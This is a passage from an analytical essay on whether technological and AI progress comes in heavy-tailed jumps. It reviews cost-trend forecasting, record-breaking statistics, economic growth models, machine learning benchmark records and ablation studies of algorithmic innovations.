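Dividing advances by a varying rate of past progress can produce a power law even if all the advances are equally large. If past rates are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, identical improvements, measured in years of progress at the past rate, follow a power law with a tail index of exactly 1. If more of the rates are close to zero, the index is lower. Many of AI Impacts' trends include centuries or millennia of very slow progress, so one would expect a low index regardless of how the sizes of the advances were distributed.

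The way the researchers chose their trends also lowers the index, because people tend to remember and suggest the most dramatic cases. If a jump's chance of entering the data were proportional to its size, a true index of 1.35 would appear as 0.35. Judging jumps for robustness has a similar effect, because Grace required a larger jump when the earlier trend was unclear. Of the 20 robust jumps, 14 exceeded 100 years, which would give an index of 0.15.

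For these reasons, 0.35 is not a usable estimate for technology in general, let alone for AI. Using it to forecast AI progress would mostly mean extrapolating from the slow pace of tower building and ocean crossings in the past.

### Cost trends chosen without regard to jumps

Studies of falling costs avoid part of this problem. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, gathered cost or price data on 66 technologies, including chemicals, transistors and solar panels, mainly on the basis of availability. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Their model is a random walk with a trend:

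y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is a random shock drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation K. Shocks do not fade, so a year of unusually fast progress leaves the cost permanently lower. For solar panels μ is −0.10 and K is 0.15, so costs fell by about 10% a year, and in a typical year they were within about 15% of the expected level.

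Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making forecasts from many past dates. At each date, they estimated μ and K from the previous five yearly changes, forecast the cost up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. This gave them 6,391 forecast errors. If shocks are independent, the average squared error τ years ahead should grow in proportion to τ + τ²/5. The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, and the τ²/5 term comes from estimating the trend from only five changes. The squared errors grew in this way but were about twice as large as predicted. The model matched them once Farmer and Lafond let part of each shock carry over into the next year.

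After rescaling, the errors from all the technologies followed a Student distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has a power-law tail with an index of 4. The tail arises because five changes give only a rough estimate of K, and a forecast looks badly wrong whenever that estimate is too small. It therefore does not imply that the shocks themselves have a power-law tail.

Farmer and Lafond report "little evidence for heavy tails" in the shocks, but they checked this only indirectly. In simulations, heavy-tailed shocks mainly increased the errors of short-range forecasts. The real errors were larger than the simple model predicted at long range too, so heavy tails were not the main thing missing from the model. Moderately heavy tails remain possible. Even the improved model slightly underestimated the errors one and two years ahead, where heavy tails would have the most effect, although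 the gap was within the margin of error.

If the model is taken literally, the cost of solar panels has less than a one in ten billion chance of getting ten years ahead of trend in a single year, because it would have to fall by two thirds. On a slow trend, though, ordinary noise can easily look like a jump. Farmer and Lafond found that K was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. If that relation held for a technology improving by only 0.1% a year, an ordinary shock of 2% would be worth about 20 years of progress, and jumps of more than ten years would happen in about three years out of ten. None of their technologies improved that slowly, so this is an extrapolation.

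A rise in production might explain some of the surprises in cost. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles, while under the generalised Moore's law that Farmer and Lafond use, cost depends only on time. Nagy and colleagues (2013), quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), found that Wright's law forecast slightly better. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts, so knowing how much production had grown would have removed few of the surprises.

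These studies are better evidence than AI Impacts' collection about how an established technology usually improves, but they are weaker evidence against rare jumps. Each series follows one technology that was already on sale, so it can't show a switch from ships to aircraft or from chemical to nuclear explosives. The significance test would also exclude a technology whose cost stayed flat except for one sudden fall, because a single large change increases the estimated noise as much as the estimated trend. Most of the 13 excluded series were for fuels, foods and chemicals, so the test probably made little difference.

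The amount of data is a more serious limit, because the 53 series contain only about 1,000 yearly costs in total. AI Impacts found about one large robust jump per thousand years of a trend, even among trends chosen for their jumps. At that rate, Farmer and Lafond's data would contain about one such jump on average, and could easily contain none.

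## Research as search: how often and by how much records fall

Cost series show how fast a technology improved, but not how many attempts the improvement took. Some economists and physicists instead model progress as a search. Each attempt has some quality, and it counts as progress only if it sets a record by beating all earlier attempts at the same task. In the simplest version, the sizes of the records can be used to infer whether quality has a heavy tail, but their dates can't.

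### When records fall

Suppose that the quality of each attempt is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. Each of the first n attempts is equally likely to be the best of them, so attempt n is a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records in n attempts is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58,

which is about 7.5 for a thousand attempts and 14.4 for a million. (The first attempt always counts as a record.) Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, shows that whether one attempt is a record is independent of whether any other is. This gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 records for a thousand attempts, so five records on one task and ten on another would not be surprising.

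The same symmetry gives the waiting times. The next w attempts contain no record exactly when the best of all n + w attempts is among the first n, which has probability n/(n + w). After 100 attempts, the next record has an even chance of taking more than another 100 attempts, about a 9% chance of taking more than 1,000 and a 1% chance of taking more than 9,900. For long waits, this probability follows a power law with a tail index of 1, so the average wait is infinite. Krug and Jain point out in *Breaking records in the evolutionary race* that Kauffman and Levin reasoned from an average wait and mistakenly concluded that the number of records grows with the base-2 logarithm of n, which would give about ten records in a thousand attempts.

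The heavy tail in waiting times comes from uncertainty about how good the current record is. Redner and Petersen calculate in *On the Role of Global Warming on the Statistics of Record-Breaking Temperatures* that the average wait for a new record is 1/p if every new attempt has a known chance p of beating the current one. Waits many times longer than that are then exponentially rare. But the current record may be merely good or an extraordinary fluke, so p is uncertain, and averaging over these possibilities produces a power law in waiting times.

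These results depend only on how the attempts rank. Squaring every score, or taking its logarithm, leaves the same attempts as records. *Extreme value and record statistics in heavy-tailed processes with long-range memory* (2011) lists the mean and variance of the number of records among the properties that are the same for every continuous distribution. Draws from a uniform distribution, which has a maximum and no tail, produce the same long waits between records as draws from a Pareto distribution. Decades without a breakthrough in a field are therefore no evidence that its breakthroughs have heavy-tailed sizes.

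Record dates can still test the model's other two assumptions, that attempts are independent and that their distribution never changes. Redner and Petersen studied 126 years of daily temperatures in Philadelphia, for which the model predicts about 5.4 record highs per calendar date, counting the first year. They argued that warming over that period was too slow to measurably affect how often records fell.

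Olympic records don't fit the model, because athletes break them far too often. Yang tried to explain this by population growth, which gives each Games a larger pool of athletes than the last. If the number of attempts grows exponentially, the chance of a record settles at a constant instead of falling as 1/n. But Krug reports that Yang estimated growth of only about 8% between Games, which implies a long-run chance of about 7% per event. That is still lower than the observed rate, so the athletes themselves must have improved.

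### How large records are

A new record is a draw from the part of the distribution above the old record, so the size of the gain depends on the shape of the tail. If quality is exponentially distributed with mean s, the average gain is s no matter how high the old record is. Under a Pareto distribution, gains grow in proportion to the old record, because the ratio of the new record to the old one always has the same distribution. Under a uniform distribution, the new record is on average halfway between the old one and the maximum, so gains shrink towards zero.

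Each new record typically divides the chance of beating it by e, or about 2.7. This makes it possible to compare typical record values for several distributions:

| Distribution of attempts | 1st record | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
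| Lognormal, median 1, σ = 2 | 2.0 | 9.1 | 27 | 65 | 140 |
| Pareto, cutoff 1, a = 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 14 | 28 |

With a normal distribution, the gains from one record to the next shrink slowly, and Redner and Petersen find that the kth record grows roughly as the square root of k. The lognormal is again hard to tell from a power law. With a Pareto distribution, each record is typically 1.9 times the one before. The lognormal's early records rise by much larger factors, and the factor falls below 1.9 only at about the seventh record, which typically takes around a thousand attempts.

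Individual gains vary widely around these typical values. Under the Pareto distribution in the table, about 3% of new records are more than ten times the record they replace. Even with uniform draws, where gains shrink on average, about 31% of records improve by more than the previous record did. *Scaling Exponent for Incremental Records* (2013) studies the chance that every record in a sequence improves by less than the one before. It finds that the differences between successive records can distinguish two sets of random sequences whose record values have the same statistics.

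Learning about the tail therefore means measuring the gains, but a single task produces very few. A thousand attempts produce six or seven gains on average, and a tail index estimated from so few has a standard error of about 40%. Pooling many tasks helps, provided that the tasks share a distribution and their scores can be put on a common scale.

### Kortum's large ideas

The model has been most influential in economics. Research employment in the United States had risen sixfold in four decades, but the number of patents and the growth rate of productivity had stayed roughly constant. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses the model to explain this. It treats research as repeated sampling of possible production techniques, so breakthroughs become harder to find as technology advances.

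*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994), an earlier version, sets out the steps. Each idea is a technique for making one product, and it earns a patent only if it beats every earlier technique for that product. The chance of this is 1 divided by the number of ideas so far. The yearly number of patents for a product is therefore the year's new research divided by the stock of all past research. If both grow at the same rate, the yearly number of patents stays constant. A sixfold rise in research over 40 years is about 4.5% a year, and at that rate each product would keep gaining a patent about once every 22 years.

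This part of the argument works for any distribution of ideas, but productivity growth depends on the distribution. If patents arrive at a constant rate and productivity grows by a constant percentage, the average patent must be a constant percentage improvement, however good the existing technique is. Kortum proves that only the Pareto distribution meets a slightly stronger condition, that the whole distribution of percentage improvements stays the same as the existing technique gets better. The proof relies on the same lack of a characteristic size that Newman describes. Productivity then grows at the growth rate of the research stock divided by the tail index a. If the research stock grows by 4.5% a year and a = 3, productivity would grow by 1.5% a year.

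In the model, a 1% rise in the research stock raises productivity by 1/a percent, where a is the tail index. Kortum compares this with econometric estimates, which are generally below 0.1% and so imply a tail index above 10. At a = 10, the average patented idea would improve a product by about 11%, and only one in a thousand would make it at least twice as good.

That is a much lighter tail than the indices of 0.6 to 1 that Silverberg and Verspagen estimated for the money value of inventions. Both can be right, because a slightly better product can earn much more in a large market. But Kortum's figure depends on the model and on economy-wide totals, because nobody measured the quality of individual inventions. With parameters that fit these estimates, industrial research also accounts for only 10% to 20% of productivity growth, so most of the growth the model was meant to explain would have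 to come from elsewhere.

The model also leaves out the possibilities that discoveries make later ones easier and that researchers choose to work on neglected products. A decline in the share of inventions that companies patent could also explain why patents failed to keep up with research. In Kortum's reading, surveys of research managers don't support this explanation, but he calls for more work on it.

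### Jones's small ideas

Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, finds that steady growth does not need a Pareto distribution if the number of attempts rises fast enough. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. If each of N ingredients can be in or out of a recipe, there are 2^N possible recipes, so each new ingredient doubles the number. Twenty ingredients allow about a million recipes, and forty allow about a trillion.

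Jones proves a general result that links the best recipe to the number tried. Let K be the number of recipes and p the chance that one more would beat the best so far. As K grows, the product K·p settles into an exponential distribution with mean 1. In other words, p is about 1/K for any continuous distribution, apart from luck. To find out how fast the best recipe improves, one only has to ask how far along the tail a point with exceedance probability 1/K lies. Ignoring constants, this gives:

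| Distribution of recipes | Best of K grows like | Steady percentage growth needs |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | √(ln K) | ln K rising exponentially |
| Exponential | ln K | ln K rising exponentially |
| Lognormal | e^√(ln K) | ln K rising with the square of time |
| Pareto | K^(1/a) | ln K rising in proportion to time |

If the number of ingredients N grows exponentially, so does ln K, and thin-tailed distributions such as the normal and the exponential are enough to produce steady growth. With heavy-tailed distributions, growth would keep accelerating if the distribution were lognormal and explode if it were Pareto.

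In Jones's terms, Pareto ideas are "large" and thin-tailed ideas are "small". With exponential draws, the average record improves on the last by about 1.4% when there are 100 ingredients and about 0.14% when there are 1,000. The economy keeps growing because records become more frequent as they become smaller. Steady productivity growth is therefore compatible with either kind of tail, but the number of records it requires differs. Kortum's model requires a constant flow of patents, while Jones's requires an exponentially rising one.

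Jones argues that the evidence favours a rising flow. The US patent office granted about 40,000 patents to domestic inventors in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, and Kortum set out to explain this stability. By 2019 the figure was 186,000, or 390,000 including foreign inventors. Patents rose between 1950 and 1990 in 121 of 129 technology classes. Other researchers identified "breakthrough" patents by comparing each patent's text with earlier and later ones, and found that their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Scientific publications have grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970.

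These counts are a weak test of the tail. Jones acknowledges that changes in patent law after 1980 may have made patents easier to get. The number of breakthrough patents was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980, then rose about eightfold in the next two decades. Kortum's model also assumes a fixed number of products. If that number has grown, total patents would rise even if each product received them at a constant rate and every idea came from a Pareto distribution.

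Some facts also count against thin tails. If every gain is small, the best technique for making a product should be only slightly better than the next best, and the gap should shrink over time. Companies' profit margins would then fall towards zero and their productivity would converge. Jones accepts that neither has happened and says a thin-tailed theory would need another explanation for the differences between companies.

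Another doubt is whether anyone could evaluate 2^N recipes. When the economist Paul Romer presented an early version of the argument, George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations were like chicken ice cream. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss such ideas at a glance, as a chess grandmaster ignores most legal moves. That is reasonable, but it weakens the assumption that recipes are independent draws, because a researcher who rules out combinations in advance is relying on similar recipes having similar results. Jones leaves correlated draws for later work but expects the results to hold if the correlation is limited.

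### Too many records for a constant search

Erdil and Sevilla (2023) compare the model with actual sequences of records in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a paper on forecasting the size of the next improvement. They prove that if attempts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the number of attempts needed to reach each successive record grows by a factor that approaches e. At a constant rate of attempts, the time between records should therefore nearly triple with each record.

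The data do not fit this model of independent draws. Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,731 world records in 25 categories of speedrunning, in which players try to finish a video game as fast as possible, along with 435 machine learning benchmarks. The gaps between records were roughly constant or grew slowly. Each speedrunning category had at least 50 records. If attempts were independent draws, it would take about 3 × 10^21 of them for the expected number of records to reach 50. Erdil and Sevilla consider the mismatch too obvious to need a statistical test.

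If the number of attempts grows exponentially, as Jones's combinations do, the gaps between records become constant again. Erdil and Sevilla object that a model this flexible can reproduce any series of records, because one can choose the rate of attempts to match the dates and then the shape of the tail to match the sizes. A good fit would then be no evidence that research works by sampling, and the fitted tail would be only as reliable as the assumed number of attempts.

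The objection is strongest when nobody has counted the attempts, as is usually the case for patents and world records. When a count exists, the rate is no longer a free parameter, so the model makes predictions that can be proved wrong.

### Attempts and records in nine fields

In May 2026 a research team published an analysis of this kind, covering 6.8 million solutions to about 6,700 tasks in nine domains:

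| Domain | Tasks | Attempts | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 | 1,169 |
| Protein structures (Protein Data Bank) | 3,644 | 143,343 | 39 |
| Artificial intelligence (Papers with Code) | 385 | 10,439 | 27 |
| Computational biomedicine (DREAM contests) | 70 | 15,529 | 222 |
| Data science (Kaggle contests) | 2,067 | 5,792,702 | 2,802 |
| Data science (TopCoder contests) | 414 | 188,807 | 456 |
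| Theoretical computer science (MATLAB contests) | 19 | 45,914 | 2,417 |
| Formula 1 racing | 41 | 589,081 | 14,368 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 | 25 |

The team found three regularities in all nine. The waits between records are heavy-tailed, with long stretches in which nobody improves on the best result. The number of records grows faster than the logarithm of the number of attempts but more slowly than the number of attempts itself. Records also cluster, in that a task with a recent record tends to get its next one soon, and the total number of records varies much more between tasks than it would if records fell independently.

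Independent draws are enough to explain the long waits. The team compares the waiting times with a power law whose tail index is 1, the value that n/(n + w) implies. The other findings, however, contradict this model, in which the number of records grows only logarithmically, its variance is slightly smaller than its mean, and a recent record does not help predict when the next will come.

A distribution that broadens with time could explain the faster accumulation of records. Krug calculates that when the spread of the attempts grows as a power of their number n, the expected number of records grows as ln n for power-law tails, (ln n)² for exponential tails and √n for uniform draws. Heavier tails lead to fewer records because an extreme early result is hard to beat, even when later attempts have a wider range. So a fast run of records is, if anything, a sign of a thin tail. But broadening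 alone can't explain the faster accumulation, because the variance in the number of records is much larger than the mean in the nine domains, whereas it was smaller than the mean in Krug's simulations.

The 2026 team attributes the three regularities to people building on the best existing solution. In its model, a solution has several components, each with a score, and its performance is a weighted sum of those scores. Each attempt is either radical, drawing new random scores for every component, or incremental, keeping the current best solution but redrawing the score of one component. If all attempts are radical, the model reduces to independent draws. If any fixed share is incremental, however small, all three regularities appear in the long run, and their leading mathematical form does not depend on the share.

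A made-up example shows why refinement matters so much. Suppose a solution has ten equally weighted components, new scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and every component of the current best solution scores 0.8, for a total of 8. An incremental attempt, which redraws one component, has a 1 in 5 chance of beating the record. A radical attempt, which redraws all ten, has about a 1 in 3,600 chance. Once every component scores 0.95, the chance falls to 1 in 20 for an incremental attempt and to less than one in a billion for a radical one.

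Refinement would also explain why records cluster. A solution with several weak components is easy to improve, so new records soon follow, while a solution whose components are all strong may stand for a long time. A recent record is therefore a sign that the current solution still has weak components.

In this model, a "radical" attempt changes much of the solution, whether or not it improves performance much. In the example with a total of 8, a successful radical attempt gains about 0.18 on average and a successful incremental one gains 0.1. This difference in gains is small compared with the difference in their chances of success, and it could be much larger or smaller with other distributions of scores.

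The team tested the model on the MATLAB contests, in which people write programs for hard computational problems. In the early contests, everyone could see and copy the leading entry from the start. Later contests kept entries secret for the first two days. The model predicts faster progress when entries are visible, because everybody can refine the best one. Phases with visible entries produced about 2.3 times as many records as secret phases of the same length.

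The contests were not randomly assigned to be open or secret, so other differences between them may have contributed. But within the later contests, records also came faster after the organisers disclosed the entries, whereas they would have slowed down if the entries were independent draws. Part of that increase could be a one-off effect, since contestants could suddenly combine two days of hidden ideas. In data-science contests without disclosure, current record holders also kept setting records at a nearly constant rate, while the rate for everyone else fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of attempts.

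The evidence for AI is thinner than it looks from the headline numbers. Kaggle supplies 85% of the attempts, while the 385 AI tasks average only 27 each. Independent draws would produce about four records in 27 attempts, which is too few to conclude much about any one task. Papers with Code also collected published results, and researchers have less reason to publish a method that doesn't beat the best one. If many failures are missing, records will seem to fall more often per attempt than they do. The same patterns appear on contest platforms, which have less of this problem because they also log unsuccessful entries.

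All three regularities describe when records fall, not by how much, so the AI data are compatible with either a thin-tailed or a heavy-tailed distribution of gains.

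## Record improvements on machine learning benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla also measured how much records improve, and their paper is the most direct evidence on the sizes of gains in AI. It covers benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, up to November 2021. They conclude that a gain ten times the usual size occurs at most about once in 50 improvements. That estimate assumes a lognormal distribution, and they had too few records to show how often much larger gains occur.

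### Why the study began with video games

Gains on different machine learning benchmarks are hard to compare because some benchmarks use game scores and others use the percentage of questions answered correctly. Records are also scarce, with only around 15 improvements on even the most frequently improved benchmarks. Speedrunning avoids both problems because every record is a time and popular games have dozens of records. Erdil and Sevilla drew their speedrunning categories from the 100 most popular games on speedrun.com, which keeps leaderboards.

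The improvements shrank as a power law in the number of records so far. According to the fitted power law, the second record in a typical category was about 8% faster than the first, and the eleventh was about 1% faster than the tenth.

To test the pattern, they fitted a model to the first ten records in each category and used it to forecast the sizes of the 1,481 later improvements. Its average error was 0.59%, compared with 0.77% for a forecast of no change. On a measure that penalises large misses more heavily, its relative advantage was much smaller (3.20% against 3.33%). Most of the large errors came from a few very large improvements, which every model they tried had trouble predicting.

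The model also leaves out lasting changes in the pace of progress. In a few categories, slow progress suddenly became fast, but Erdil and Sevilla had too few examples to model this. The omission matters for sudden progress because Grace found that, in the history of technology, such changes often coincided with jumps.

### The model for benchmarks

For machine learning, Erdil and Sevilla collected 1,552 improvements on 435 benchmarks from the website Papers with Code. They kept only benchmarks with scores between 0% and 100%, wrote each score as an error rate and converted it to log-odds. The size of an improvement, d, is the drop in log-odds from one record to the next. Their model is

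ln d = α + β·ln t + ε,

where t is the number of records so far, α is the benchmark's own starting level, β is the rate at which gains shrink and ε is a random term with a normal distribution. Taking exponentials gives

d = e^α · t^β · e^ε.

Each gain is the benchmark's typical first gain multiplied by a factor that shrinks as records accumulate and by a random lognormal factor.

The benchmarks had fewer than four improvements on average and at most 13, which is too few to fit each benchmark separately. Erdil and Sevilla therefore used a random-effects model, which assumes that the benchmarks' values of α come from one normal distribution and estimates that distribution from all the benchmarks. They gave every benchmark the same β because letting it vary did not improve the fit.

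They fitted the model to the 254 benchmarks with at least four records, holding back the last improvement on each as a test. The results differ from those for speedruns mainly in the slope:

| | Benchmarks | Speedruns, first 10 records | Speedruns, first 50 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvements used | 967 | 225 | 1,225 |
| Slope β | −0.57 | −1.30 | −0.93 |
| Standard error of β | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
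| Log standard deviation of ε | 1.08 | 0.89 | 1.07 |

On an average benchmark, the typical first gain is 0.21 in log-odds and the typical tenth gain is 0.06. A gain of 0.21 would lower a 20% error rate to 16.8%, and a gain of 0.06 would lower it to 19.1%.

On the improvements held back for testing, the model's forecasts had an error of 16.9%, by the measure that penalises large misses, compared with 24.0% for a forecast of no change. A forecast of no change is easy to beat here, because every test case was an improvement and the forecast was therefore always too low. For speedruns, Erdil and Sevilla also compared the model with a moving average of past gains, but the benchmark series were too short for a good comparison of this kind.

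They also tried an exponential decline, in which each typical gain is a fixed fraction of the one before. Its error was 17.3%, too close to the power law's 16.9% to choose between them. *Power Laws in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, a summary by Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, acknowledges that the benchmark data provide no definitive evidence of a power-law decline.

One of their main conclusions, that benchmarks were far from saturation (the point where scores can hardly rise any further), depends on the power law, which the data could not confirm. Under a power law with β above −1, the gains add up without limit and the error rate approaches zero. Under an exponential decline, they add up to a finite total, so the error rate levels off above zero.

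Saturated benchmarks are also easy to miss in such data. A benchmark that has reached its limit stops producing records, and because the model counts records rather than years, a long period without progress does not affect the slope.

The comparison with speedruns suggests that returns diminished more slowly on benchmarks. The benchmark series are short, so it is fairer to compare them with the first ten speedrun records. The slope for those records is −1.30, which makes the difference larger.

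### The power law is not the size distribution

The power law in this model describes how improvements shrink as records accumulate. The random term ε, not the power law, determines how often an improvement is far above the typical size for its place in the sequence. Erdil and Sevilla assume that ε is normally distributed, which makes the sizes around the trend lognormal.

If gains shrank steadily with a slope of −0.57, they would look like a Pareto distribution with a tail index of about 1.75 when pooled. But over 13 improvements the trend lowers the typical gain by a factor of only about 4, while the middle 95% of gains at any one point in the sequence span a factor of more than 50. Most of the variation in size is therefore random scatter around the trend.

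With a log standard deviation of 1.08, about two thirds of gains lie within a factor of 2.9 of the typical one. The chance of a gain more than ten times the typical one is 1 in 61, which agrees with Erdil and Sevilla's "once every fifty times at most". Among gains at the same stage on similar benchmarks, the largest 1% would make up about 11% of the total. This is only moderate concentration, close to the 12% implied by Radicchi and colleagues' common curve for citations.

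AlexNet's 2012 result in the ImageNet competition was a gain of at least 0.53 in log-odds, nearly four times the typical second gain on an average benchmark (0.14). Under the statistical model, a gain that large has about a one in ten chance of occurring.

### Tenfold and hundredfold gains

The lognormal assumption matters little for tenfold gains but a great deal for larger ones. A Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.49 has the same median as the fitted lognormal and gives the same 1.6% chance of a tenfold gain. The table compares the two above the median, along with a thin-tailed exponential that has the same median:

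| Gain, as a multiple of the typical one | Exponential | Lognormal, σ = 1.08 | Pareto, a = 1.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 6.5 | 1 in 10 |
| More than 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 61 | 1 in 61 |
| More than 30 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 310 |
| More than 100 | 1 in 10^30 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

The Pareto and the lognormal give tenfold gains the same probability, but a hundredfold gain is about 50 times as likely under the Pareto. The 967 improvements in the fit are too few to show which distribution is right. Under the Pareto, the expected number of hundredfold gains among them is about 0.5, so there is a 60% chance of seeing none. Under the lognormal, the expected number is about 0.01.

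Erdil and Sevilla checked the tail against the data, but not far enough out to distinguish the lognormal from the Pareto. They report that about 2% of the model's errors were off by a factor of 7.4, roughly as expected. Under the lognormal, 3.2% of gains are more than 7.4 times the typical gain, compared with 2.6% under the Pareto and 0.6% under the exponential. The reported 2% would be evidence against the exponential if those errors were all gains above the trend, but Erdil and Sevilla do not give the direction of the errors.

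The size of the scatter doesn't prove a heavy tail either. An exponential distribution isn't heavy-tailed, yet the natural logarithm of an exponentially distributed quantity has a standard deviation of 1.28, more than the 1.08 that Erdil and Sevilla measured.

The theory of records gives a reason to expect thin tails on this scale. With independent draws from a normal distribution, typical gains would shrink roughly as t^(−0.5), close to the measured slope of −0.57, and the gains around that trend would be nearly exponentially distributed. Pareto draws would make gains grow instead. This is only a hint about the tail, because Erdil and Sevilla doubt that research works by such draws.

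### Selection, ceilings and missing attempts

The choice of benchmarks probably hides some large gains. A benchmark needed at least four records to enter the fit, so one that a single method nearly solved, leaving little room for further records, would tend to drop out. (Erdil and Sevilla also write that they included only benchmarks with eight or more records, but that would require at least 3,045 improvements on 435 benchmarks, about twice as many as they had.)

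Other features of the data could make gains look larger than they were. If nobody submitted an intermediate result to Papers with Code, two modest improvements would appear as one large one. The first score on a new benchmark may also come from a weak baseline that its creators included for comparison, which would inflate the next gain and make the decline look steeper than it was.

Even in log-odds, a benchmark's limited number of questions caps the gains it can measure. On an average benchmark, a hundredfold first gain would be 21 in log-odds, enough to take the error rate from 50% to less than one in a billion. A test with 10,000 questions cannot measure an error rate between zero and one in 10,000. The Pareto column therefore can't be literally accurate for gains that large on an ordinary benchmark. The difference between the curves matters more for measures without such a cap, such as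 the training compute that a new method saves.

Small tests also add noise. For a model that gets 90% of 1,000 questions right, the log-odds have a standard error of about 0.11 from chance alone, roughly twice the typical tenth gain. Comparing two models on the same questions removes part of this noise, but what remains affects small gains most. The distribution is fitted to the logarithm of each gain, so errors in the smallest gains can noticeably widen it, which would make the estimate for tenfold gains too high.

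Neither data set records how many attempts each improvement took. A reader of Sevilla's earlier *Analysis of world records in speedrunning* asks whether anyone could estimate the total number of runs, since differences in effort might explain why some games improved faster than others. Likewise, a tenfold gain on a benchmark might come from an unusually good idea or from an unusually large amount of work since the last record.

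"Once in 50" is also a rate per improvement, not per year. A benchmark with two records a year would take 25 years to produce 50 improvements. However, the model predicts about 25 tenfold gains among the 1,552 improvements in the whole data set, so someone who follows hundreds of benchmarks should expect such gains regularly. Many will be modest in absolute terms. If the tenth improvement on an average benchmark were tenfold, it would lower an error rate of 20% to about 12%.

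### From single benchmarks to general capability

Policymakers and safety researchers are usually more concerned about a jump across many capabilities at once. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, a broad review of what AI systems can do and the risks they pose, called sudden large performance improvements unlikely but possible. It cited only Erdil and Sevilla's study for this and cautioned that the evidence was very limited. The report made this claim while discussing new algorithms, but benchmark records also improve because developers use more compute and data, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of algorithms.

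The 2026 edition discusses sudden gains mainly in terms of specific capabilities, which can appear unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable these gains are. The edition also sets out four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from a standstill to rapid acceleration, and treats all four as plausible.

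It also cites a pilot survey about a general speed-up, in which forecasters estimated the chance that a two-year period in the next few years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. These estimates are expert judgements and don't come from a fitted distribution. They also concern a sustained change of pace, which Erdil and Sevilla's model does not include.

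*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) bases its safety plans on the assumption that general capabilities won't make large jumps relative to computing power, research effort and data. It argues that such jumps are rare in other technologies and that ordinary scaling has tended not to produce them on sufficiently broad benchmarks. Under this assumption, narrow capabilities can still jump, and progress over time can still be rapid if the inputs accelerate, for instance because AI systems automate research.

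Averaging explains part of the smoothness of broad benchmarks. If a model's gain is ten times the typical size on one of 20 equally weighted tests and typical on the other 19, its average gain is only 1.45 times the typical one. But averaging has this effect only if large gains on different tests are mostly unrelated. If a new method produced gains ten times the typical size on all 20 tests, the average gain would also be ten times the typical size. Erdil and Sevilla's model treats the random part of each gain as independent, so it can't be used to estimate how often large gains occur together.

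### Evidence since 2021

A limited search found no replication of the analysis on records from 2022 to 2026. Progress on at least one well-known benchmark, MATH, has been much faster than the 2021 fit would suggest for an average benchmark. The best score on this set of mathematics problems rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% in 2024, a gain of 5.8 in log-odds. That would take about 100 records at the model's average gain per record, and about 18 even if typical gains on MATH were two standard deviations above those of an average benchmark.

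MATH is a favourable example, and a fair comparison would need to count the records set in between. The rise could have come from a few very large gains or from many ordinary ones in quick succession, and only the former would be evidence about the tail. The 2021 model also has no term for the growth in compute, which may have made typical gains larger.

A replication would also have to deal with contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the benchmark's questions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this among the main weaknesses of current capability tests and notes that most developers neither track nor disclose it. Contamination can raise a score sharply without any advance in the model's abilities, so it could create false jumps in the upper tail of the distribution, where data are scarcest.

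## Experiments on individual algorithmic innovations

Benchmark records combine the effects of better methods, more compute and better data, but experiments can isolate the effect of a single innovation. Researchers remove it from a model, retrain the model and measure how much more compute it needs to do equally well. They have measured only about a dozen innovations, far too few to fit the tail of a distribution. The largest, the switch to the transformer, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 5 in small experiments and would cut it by a factor of several hundred at the scale of recent frontier models, if the savings keep growing with scale as they did in the experiments.

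### How an ablation measures size

An ablation measures how much an innovation helps by removing it from a modern model. To test rotary encoding, a way of giving a language model information about the order of words, researchers train one model with it and another with the older method, adjusting the training settings again for the second. They then compare how many arithmetic operations each model needs before its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), falls to a chosen level. If the modern version needs 1.00 × 10^15 operations and the older version needs 1.44 × 10^15, rotary encoding reduces the computation needed by a factor of 1.44.

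Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define the size of an innovation as a function f of compute. The new algorithm needs compute C/f(C) to reach the loss that the old one reaches with compute C. They let f vary with scale, whereas earlier work mostly assumed that it was constant.

They wanted to explain a 2024 estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The estimate came from a statistical analysis of published results for hundreds of language models, not from experiments.

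Gundlach and colleagues ran their ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained each version on 20 tokens of web text per parameter, tried several learning rates and compared the versions at a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach. Models at that loss are very weak, about as uncertain as if they were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.

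Most of the gains were small:

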